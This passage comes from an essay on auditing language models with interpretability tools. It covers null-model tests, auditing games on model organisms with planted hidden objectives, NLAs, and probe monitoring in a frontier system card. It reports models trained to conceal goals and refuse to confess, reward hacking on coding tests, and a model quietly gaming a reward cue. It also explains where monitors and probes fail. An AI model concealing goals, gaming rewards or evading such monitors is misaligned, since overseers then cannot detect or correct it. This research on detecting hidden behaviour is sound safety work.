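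For each of the nine hypotheses, at least four teams got a significant result, so a researcher who tried enough reasonable methods could have found support for any of them. An auditor has similar freedom, since five layers, four SAEs and three thresholds already allow 60 analyses. If the report describes only one, readers can't tell how many chances the auditor had to find something. Publishing the scores of all the features, not just those that passed the threshold, would at least let readers see how close the others came.

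### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers who compare networks with brains use a network with random weights as their equivalent of the dead salmon. It is a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism they are looking for, and they run the same analysis on it as on the real one. Untrained networks predict brain data fairly well. When Storrs and colleagues compared nine vision networks, the trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in human IT cortex than the untrained ones, so the untrained ones accounted for nearly two-thirds as much. Feghhi and colleagues found that untrained GPT2-XL also predicted brain activity, but only because of sentence length and position.

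Without comparing a trained network to a random one, a researcher might credit the trained network's entire score to what it learned. Some findings pass this test. For example, Cichy and colleagues reported an order of layers that their random network did not reproduce.

### Dead salmons in AI

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures among the tools AI researchers use. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to the output, can look plausible even after researchers randomise the network's weights. Probes can recover information from randomised representations with surprisingly high accuracy. Exhaustive searches of toy networks for circuits, the subnetworks that supposedly carry out a task, found many incompatible answers, including for random networks. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that methods for matching a network to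 a proposed algorithm can, in general, also find a match in a random network.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on copies of these models with random weights. Another language model wrote an explanation for each sampled feature, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a text activate the feature. Explanations of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model at the largest size, but lower at the smallest sizes. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent input. Scores then fell almost to chance.

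The features themselves did differ. Those from the random copies mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they were more abstract. An average explanation score can't show this difference, because a feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to explain.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a demonstration with BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged its activations over each sentence. At each layer, they tested whether the principal components correlated with the reviewer's opinion of the film. Some did at p < 0.05, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the opinion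 better than chance on sentences not used in its training.

The probe's success is harder to dismiss than the correlations because a BERT with random weights still carries information about the review. "Awful" and "superb" enter the network as different vectors, and the random layers scramble that difference without erasing it. A proper correction removes the dead salmon's apparent responses, since the salmon has no information about the photographs, but more data would only make the probe's success more certain. It would still be wrong to conclude that BERT had learned to recognise opinions.

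### Four kinds of failure

The paper separates four problems that researchers often call fragility. The first is estimation error, where a result depends on chance features of the sample, the random seed or the number of tests. The salmon result is an example, and ordinary statistics can deal with this kind of error.

Misspecification means even the best explanation the method allows fits badly. For example, if a model encodes a belief as a curved pattern, no linear probe will describe it well, however much data the auditor collects.

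Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, and the paper considers this the deepest problem. In its example, a network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes A and B, and then outputs

Y = A or B.

A researcher looking for the circuit responsible can switch off B and find that A alone reproduces every output, or switch off A and find the same for B. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. If the researcher instead sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B would output 0. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network in both kinds of test. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

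The last problem is that the quantity measured may not match the claim, as when a researcher treats readable information as information the model uses. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that avoiding circularity does not solve this problem. The researchers selected SAE features using 7,063 prompts and measured the features' effects using 1,755 others. Ablating features chosen by correlation still had smaller effects than ablating features chosen by a gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the activations would alter the output.

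In one case, the model had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top feature in a statistical ranking barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this example after seeing their results, so the averages are better evidence.

### Testing against a null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers run their whole analysis on B null models as well as on the real one. If T is the score of interest, such as a probe's accuracy, the p-value is

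p = (1 + number of null models that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With 100 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe. Probes for opinions in film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, were significantly better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

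The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and had random weights in all the later layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond its embeddings. Comparing it only with guessing would have credited the later layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

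Beating a fully random network is a low bar. Full randomisation removes everything that training taught the model, including grammar and the meanings of words. If a deception probe works better on a trained model than on a random copy, the reason may only be that the trained model understands the text. A stronger null model keeps as much as possible of what the trained model has, apart from the thing the researcher claims to have found. The paper lists several options, which support different conclusions:

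| Null model | What it preserves | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The whole model | The activations contain some information about the label |
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Training added relevant information |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the model knows about single tokens | The layers add to that knowledge |
| One block of layers random | The rest of the network | That block contributes |
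| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and linearly readable information | The result depends on particular neurons or directions |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the model had learned by then | Later training added the information |

The wrong choice can make the test useless. An RSA score based on Euclidean distances, for example, would be the same after a rotation.

A checkpoint from just before a suspicious round of fine-tuning is probably the most useful option for an auditor, although the paper only proposes it and does not test it. The checkpoint already has language ability and a concept of deception, so a signal that appears only after the fine-tuning is much better evidence of a new goal than one that is merely absent from a random network. The comparison fails if the model acquired the goal before the checkpoint, because the checkpoint then has it too. It also can't separate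 a hidden goal from anything else the model learned in the same round, which is why Petrowitsch and colleagues trained controls on the same prompts with normal answers.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, similarly argues that researchers studying brain networks should build established facts into a benchmark model and claim a discovery only if the data show something the benchmark doesn't explain. Rubinov estimates that failure to do this affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade. In an audit, the established facts might include the topic and length of each transcript and the wording of its prompt.

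Researchers can also randomise the tool instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE kept its random starting values throughout training. When a classifier could use five features at a time, the partly random versions scored within 3% to 8% of the ordinary ones. Good results on this test are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the features the model uses.

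### Is the structure in a random network real?

One could object that these analyses of random networks have found something real. Heap and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Text is sparse, in the sense that any given passage involves only a few of all possible concepts. If an input x combines a few active features z along directions D, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

x = Dz, so Wx = (WD)z.

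If an input combines a few features, a random linear map turns it into a combination of the same few features along new directions. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but toy simulations by Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks can preserve this sparsity and may even increase it. A sparse autoencoder trained on a random network might therefore be describing the network's activations correctly.

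The objection is right about what the activations contain. Whether the result counts as a false positive depends on what the auditor claims. For a filter that flags transcripts mentioning fraud, it doesn't matter whether the information comes from training or from the input. But an auditor who claims that a model intends to deceive its user needs more evidence than information that any network would pick up from the words in the transcript.

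The gain over a null model can leave out information that the trained model has. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token embeddings, and a trained model can use it without making it easier to read from later layers. In the geography test, the embeddings were a product of training, so the gain over the null understates what the model learned. When the gain is small, the probe provides little evidence about the later layers, but the model may still have the information.

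### Searching for something alarming

An auditor who reads thousands of generated explanations is running thousands of informal tests, usually without a p-value for any of them. Suppose an NLA describes 20,000 activations of a harmless model, and one description in 1,000 mistakenly mentions concealment (NLAs do invent details). The auditor will find about 20 alarming descriptions. A report quoting the three most striking could look the same as a report on a dangerous model.

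The remedy is to run the same search on the same transcripts with a control model and compare the counts. If the control produces 20 alarming descriptions and the suspect model produces 60, chance is an unlikely explanation, because independent errors would make a count of 20 vary by only about √20 ≈ 4.5. However, descriptions of neighbouring tokens probably share mistakes, so counting transcripts with at least one alarming description would be safer. The control also needs an NLA of comparable quality, since a worse one might make more errors.

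For SAE features with labelled transcripts, the auditor can test the whole search. They shuffle the labels, repeat the search, and record the highest score that any of the 10,000 features reaches. After 999 shuffles, they check whether the highest score with the real labels beats at least 95% of those maxima. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the same idea in a simulation to set the minimum size for a cluster of voxels. The test also accounts for the choice of layer and SAE if the auditor repeats those choices in every shuffle. But shuffling rules out only chance, so a feature that tracks role-play instead of deception would still pass.

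A strict threshold can make an audit miss a dangerous goal, which may be worse than investigating a false alarm. Bennett and colleagues accept a lenient threshold for choosing where to look, provided that the real test uses independent data. An auditor with 10,000 features could therefore keep every one that passes at 5% on one set of transcripts, including about 500 false hits, and test those again on a second set. Using 5% again would leave about 25 false hits. A Bonferroni correction for 500 tests sets the threshold at 0.0001, which is 20 times as lenient as correcting for all 10,000. The auditor has to collect the second set without using the features being tested. If the auditor looks for transcripts in which the "deception" feature is active, that feature will pass no matter what it responds to.

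## Do the tools find hidden behaviour when the answer is known?

Strict thresholds and control models reduce false alarms, but they don't show whether a tool would find a dangerous goal if the model had one. Researchers test this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. This test, called an auditing game, is the counterpart of a model recovery test in neuroscience.

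### The first organism

The game took its current form in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025). Their model organism is the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that puts chocolate into every recipe. Its hidden objective is to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that lists 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. They then taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective.

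People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same organism to auditing agents, which can start each attempt without knowing the answer. Their agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the organism's own training data, but failed with an SAE trained on text that lacked the documents about the Oxford paper. The successful SAE may have mainly helped the agents search the training data, which an outside auditor usually doesn't have.

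### Fifty-six models that won't confess

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers implanted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training it either on chats that demonstrate the behaviour or on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. Many of the resulting models revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using one of two methods. The milder method trains the model on replies that don't reveal the behaviour, while the stronger one (KTO) also penalises replies that do. The combinations give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

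The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
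| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues a raw text instead of answering in a chat. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. All three are black-box methods, and they can reveal a secret that the model has learned to hide only when responding as the assistant.

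The scaffold is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the method, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. Without it, the agents used these methods badly. They never called text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When they had prefilling, they often used it to supply words the target would probably have produced anyway. The gain of 17 to 23 points therefore comes from the scaffold's help in using the methods.

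White-box tools gave a smaller and less reliable benefit. On models trained on documents and then trained against confessing with the milder method, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The best tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a form of steering. Neither SAEs nor the logit lens, which translates an activation from the middle of the network into words from the model's vocabulary, helped much on any type of model.

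The comparison doesn't show that activations contain less useful information than outputs do. The scaffold wrote new prompts to suit the investigation, whereas the SAE, the logit lens and the oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts. White-box tools might do better with prompts that were also written for the investigation.

Agents also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the test answers into its code. The SAE found features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. Steering towards honesty instead gave the agents misleading evidence to pursue, because it often made models confess to misbehaviour they did not have.

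A white-box tool could make a large difference in individual cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. But it also found it in 15 runs with scaffolded text completion, a black-box tool.

### What a tool adds to asking

If prompting alone can reveal a hidden behaviour, an apparent gain from a white-box tool may only reflect better questioning. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. Suppose an SAE leads an agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers reveal the behaviour. A better list of questions might have done the same without access to activations.

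They also proved a limit on what such a tool can add. Let D be the questions and answers the auditor has seen, V any explanation the model has given, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √[½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)].

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the next answer for someone who already knows the transcript, the explanation and the new input. If the model has honestly explained its whole rule, I is zero and the tool can't improve the best possible prediction.

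The limit is less strict when some information is missing. A gain of 5 percentage points requires only 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in a coin toss. The limit also holds only for a perfect predictor, so a real agent that reads the transcript carelessly could still benefit from a tool that repeats what is in it.

To control for the confounder, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to give yes-or-no answers according to hidden rules. In the three scenarios, the model decided whether to buy a car, choose a film or violate a safety policy. Each input had ten named fields, such as a car's year, colour and price. Each rule was a decision tree that tested one to four of these fields, and its depth was the number it tested. A rule of depth one might be "yes if the car is from 2010 or earlier".

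A third of the models learned only to answer, a third learned to add the true reason, and a third learned to add a false reason that cites fields the rule doesn't use. Each combination of scenario, depth and type of explanation had 20 models.

Every agent saw the same ten inputs with the model's answers, and most also saw the output of one tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 worked out a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 used the rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage predicted correctly, averaged over scenarios and depths.

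| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanations were true, asking the model worked best. When they were missing or false, gradient attribution and relevance patching were the most useful tools, with gains of about 3 to 5 points. Gradient attribution estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one field changed slightly. Relevance patching, a related method, passes relevance scores backwards through the network. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another, never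 improved on the ten examples by more than half a point.

To find out why, Zhong and colleagues checked what the tools' scores for each field depended on in the car scenario. With relevance patching, 56% of the variance in the scores came from whether the field was part of the hidden rule, and only 3% from which field it was. With the logit lens, the figures were 2% and 47%. The logit lens mostly detects that the input mentions a field such as colour, whether or not colour affects the answer. Because the rules were known, this comparison measures the difference between information a model represents and information it uses.

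The gains from gradients look smaller beside another baseline. A simple program that used nothing from inside the models, but was designed for rules that were decision trees, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. When the explanations were false, its score was within a quarter of a percentage point of relevance patching's. Knowing the form of the rule helped almost as much as the best white-box tool, although an auditor of a real model wouldn't have that information.

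Relevance patching helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. Without explanations, it raised the agents' F1 score for naming the fields in the rule from 62% to 78% (F1 penalises both missed and wrong fields). The agents still had to work out the thresholds, such as the year or price at which the answer changes. On rules of depth four, every agent with a tool predicted only 57% to 61% of answers correctly, about what one might get by always guessing the more common answer. An AI research agent then spent 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the method, but gained only 1 to 2 points.

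### Traces of narrow training

All these tests use models that researchers fine-tuned to have a behaviour, and that training can itself make the behaviour easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared the activations of 33 organisms with those of the models they came from, using only the first five tokens of random web texts unrelated to the planted behaviours. An agent that could read the translated differences and send five prompts to both models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. With the differences but no prompts, the figure was 82%. An agent with 50 prompts but no access to activations managed 39%.

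The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict them better by representing baking all the time. When the researchers removed the baking direction, or its equivalent in other organisms, the models predicted their fine-tuning data worse. Two of the three models tested also predicted unrelated text better. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. A tool could therefore do very well on organisms and find nothing in a model that acquired a bad goal during broad training.

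The paper recommends mixing unrelated text into the training data. Even one part in ten of unrelated text weakened the traces considerably, and when the two were mixed equally, the agents' average grades fell below the level for naming the subject. But some models then also learned the planted facts less well, so the weaker traces may partly reflect a weaker behaviour.

### The same behaviour from different recipes

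Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated the two by adjusting the training until different recipes produced about the same amount of the behaviour. They trained 61 small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to favour Italian food, or to bring up submarines whenever the subject was military. Some models learned from chats or documents, and others by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. In the most realistic recipe, the researchers mixed these pairs into an open model's original training data and repeated that stage of its training.

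The tools' success still varied widely between recipes. Activation oracles and steering did worst or second worst on the realistic recipe in nearly every comparison. The researchers trained 96 more models, each of which learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on the original organisms but only 16.3% on the imitators. For imitators of DPO-trained models, the figure was 5.6%. One possible reason is that an imitator never sees the unnatural training texts, only another model's ordinary writing.

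Training the cake models again with the data in a different order changed little, so chance in training doesn't explain the differences between recipes. But the models have only about a billion parameters, and the behaviours are harmless. The realistic recipe also covers only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect a behaviour learned earlier to be even harder to find, but did not test this.

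Their results conflict with the advice to mix in unrelated text. With the behaviour held at the same strength, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text made activation oracles clearly worse in two of eight comparisons, clearly better in two, and no different in four. A weaker behaviour in the earlier experiments could explain part of the disagreement, but not easily all of it, because a later check of the document-trained cake models showed almost the same traces with and without mixing. About 25% of the words translated from the activation differences were relevant to the behaviour with mixing, and 22.5% without. The earlier experiments also included false facts about cakes, but in other base models.

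### Damage from training

That check comes from Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), who argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that an organism should still resemble an ordinary model in its knowledge, conversation, written reasoning and activations. By this standard, many published organisms are damaged. For 80 of the Pando models that give no explanations, they retrained the original Gemma model on the same 80 rules, using DPO instead of the usual imitation of answers.

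The published models scored 86% as high as the original Gemma on a test of chat quality. A language model could distinguish their reasoning on school mathematics problems from Gemma's about 77% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For the retrained models this fell to about 55%, and chat quality recovered. Both the published and retrained models followed their rules with at least 95% accuracy, so testing only the planted behaviour would not have revealed the damage.

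Wang and colleagues then ran nine of Pando's methods on both versions. The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. For one rule of depth three, retraining raised the logit lens's accuracy from 56% to 76%. Across the 80 pairs, changes in the measures of damage explained 25% of the variance in how much the logit lens improved, beyond what the depth of the rule explained. Circuit tracing showed a similar relation, but it depended on individual models. The logit lens's poor result in Pando may therefore be partly due to how the models were trained, though a correlation across models can't show that the logit lens would match gradients on undamaged ones.

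Differences in the difficulty of the rules nearly produced a false finding in an earlier step of their analysis. Some trees of depth three have branches that make no difference, so a single field decides the answer. Such rules are easier to guess, and learning them does less damage to a model's general knowledge. As a result, every tool seemed to work better on the published models with more general knowledge. The agent that saw only the ten examples also did better on those models, though their general knowledge couldn't have helped it. The correlations disappeared once the researchers accounted for the difficulty of the rules. Comparing two models with the same rule avoids the problem.

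Pando also shows that results can vary widely between runs. When an agent with relevance patching made five attempts on one organism, with the same ten examples each time, its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Pando's averages over hundreds of models are much more stable than a case study with one run would be.

Results on the Lottery models suggest that the training recipe can favour one tool over another. Wang and colleagues tested 19 of these models and found that the logit lens, applied to the organism's own activations, revealed more about the behaviour in models trained with DPO than in the others. Activation oracles had done badly on some DPO models. A benchmark with only one recipe could therefore rank either tool above the other, depending on the recipe.

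It isn't clear that a behaviour is generally easier to read when training damages the model less. Wang and colleagues trained 163 medical model organisms to be biased by a patient's race, sex or age, and found that the relation depended on the bias. Race bias was easier to read from the activations of models that had kept more medical knowledge, but sex bias was harder to read from the activations of models that had kept better chat quality.

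### NLAs on the first organism

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model organism from the first auditing game. Their auditing agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know the paper about the game. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the organism knew its habits exploited documented biases in reward models.

Agents with an NLA could do this without any of the organism's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the answer, and found the habit described as a known bias of reward models. An SAE trained on similarly generic text had features for individual habits but not for the motive, and did not help. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not agents that could search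 only the pretraining data, because those agents found the Oxford documents almost at once by searching for "reward model".

This is the strongest result for a white-box tool in an auditing game, but it rests on a single organism, and parts of the design favoured the NLA. The researchers placed it at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer wouldn't have had that earlier work to guide the choice of layer. The researchers also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the old rules gave it too little credit. The change seems fair, and they settled the new rules before grading all the runs, but it makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones.

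The NLA also began as a copy of the organism, so it had already learned about the Oxford paper. It might mention reward models because of what it learned from the documents, even when the activation it is describing contains nothing about them. An auditor who only wants to discover the motive may not care where the information came from, but the source matters for a claim about what the model was representing as it answered. One could test this by giving the same NLA activations from the original Claude Haiku 3.5, which had never learned about the paper.

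### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had intended the models to learn. They ran several models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and looked for surprising answers. An agent then edited the prompts to find out what caused those answers. For example, when Gemma-3-27B was given a line of code that produces random numbers from 2 to 11, it usually gave the top of the range as 9. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

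Each experiment became a question about whether a certain edit would change the behaviour. A second agent answered from the original conversation, with or without a tool for reading the model's activations. The table shows the agent's AUROC on 1,294 such questions about Gemma, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
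| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any agent, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. Neither more tool calls nor a night of automatic adjustments to the prompts and settings helped. Karvonen had led the development of activation oracles, and Ong had helped develop NLAs, so bias against these tools is an unlikely explanation.

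The tools did affect the agents' answers. With an NLA, Opus became more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's channel on Twitch, a video site, and filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

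The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA output explicitly stated the cause for only three.

### How far the designs explain the conflict

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference from auditing games to the location of the cause. In an auditing game, a planted motive can show up as something unrelated to the conversation, such as a mention of reward models in a recipe, so an agent can look for anything that doesn't belong. The cause of the Twitch error was already in the prompt. A tool that lists what the model represents will include that cause among everything else, and the agent still has to work out which item led to the error.

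This explanation also fits the Pando results. All ten fields were in the input. Tools that list what the model represents didn't help, while tools that estimate the effect of a change did. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradient methods. They allowed only tools that read activations, because an agent that could intervene on the prompt or the model could find the answer almost directly. Their result is therefore evidence against using activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs to explain a particular answer, but it doesn't show whether gradients would have helped.

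The tasks also differ in whether the agent has to come up with the hypothesis itself. In an auditing game, it must think of the hidden behaviour among countless possibilities, and one strange word can be enough to suggest it. In the August test, it receives a specific hypothesis and has to judge it. A tool could therefore be good for suggesting hypotheses but poor for checking them. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that coming up with a hypothesis is often the hard part. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours that NLAs had helped to explain, and the models named the published cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But someone had already noticed those behaviours, and a hidden motive may not produce any that people notice.

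Differences in design also explain much of the disagreement about black-box methods. The agents that succeeded on 91% of organisms could compare each one with the model it came from, while the black-box agents in the same comparison had to write their own prompts. In AuditBench, the white-box tools had no original model for comparison, the targets were trained not to confess, and the best black-box methods used a scaffold. No study has yet compared a scaffolded black-box agent with an agent that can compare activations with the original model, on organisms made by the realistic recipe.

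The explanation based on foreign content is also untested. A direct test would give two agents the same model organism, asking one to discover the planted behaviour and the other to predict which prompt edits change it. If the tools helped only the first agent, the difference between the tasks would explain the conflicting results. If they helped both, the more likely explanation would be that planted behaviour is easier to read than behaviour a model acquires in ordinary training.

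## How are internal readings used in audits of frontier models today?

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model can check an auditor's answer against what they planted. Nobody has a known answer for a new frontier model, so its developer has to check internal readings in other ways. Anthropic describes its methods in system cards, the reports it publishes alongside new models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers one model released in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic trained probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and evaluation awareness, and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A Claude-based pipeline grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and researchers read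 the most worrying ones. Another Claude-based agent used an NLA to examine flagged transcripts, looking for places where the NLA's descriptions conflicted with what the model had written.

Probes take little enough compute to run on everything, whereas an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. A probe can be useful for screening even if its label is wrong. For example, a "feeling bored" probe flagged a transcript in which the model had found the finished solution in a project's history and used it, which the task did not forbid. Anthropic fixed some training problems that the monitoring revealed, but never used probe scores directly as a training signal. Doing so could have taught the model to keep the scores low without changing its behaviour.

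The card describes eight cases from this search in detail. They are among the most notable results of a very large search, so they show what can happen but not how often.

### How an NLA learns to describe activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs in two stages. In the first, they cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use to predict the next words. They then trained both halves of the NLA on Claude's summaries. After this stage, the NLAs typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

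The second stage trains the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation. If three of them lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the variance explained from 38% to 71%.

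Some early runs without the first stage produced garbled text from which the reconstructor could still recover the activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the final NLAs' descriptions also contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

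The first stage also introduces a bias that is hard to measure. Opus 4.5 generated guesses about what a model reading the text might be thinking about, without access to the activations, and the verbaliser learned to write similar guesses. The researchers tried to limit the problem by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations with an assistant.

To find out how often the descriptions are wrong, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input text and check them. They call the rate of false claims substantial, and it stayed about the same throughout the second stage. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details. One description of a text about Korean historical records got the subject right but named a chronicle the text did not mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually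 harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

These checks cover only claims about the input. An auditor can read the text to see whether it mentions a chronicle, but can't confirm that way whether the model suspects a test. Repetition is also weaker evidence for claims about what the model suspects, because a verbaliser that tends to interpret a certain kind of scenario as a test may do so at every token.

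### What the team checked in Claude Opus 4.6

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the auditors used NLAs to suggest explanations for odd behaviour and then looked for other evidence. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model answered in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian answer. The team examined five such transcripts, each with a different language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual answer and rarely any other, so the mentions of foreign languages weren't arbitrary.

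This led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the data and found some. This is strong confirmation because anyone can check the examples without trusting the NLA. To prove that the examples caused the behaviour, the team would have had to retrain the model without them.

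In another case, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much SAE features contribute to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it contributed more to the answer than the tool's result did. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

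In a third check, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and converted that edit into a change in the model's activations. This produced more odd numbers than pushing the activations in a random direction. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the effect can't come from making the model more likely to output a word in the description. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team apparently could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

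### Unspoken awareness of a test

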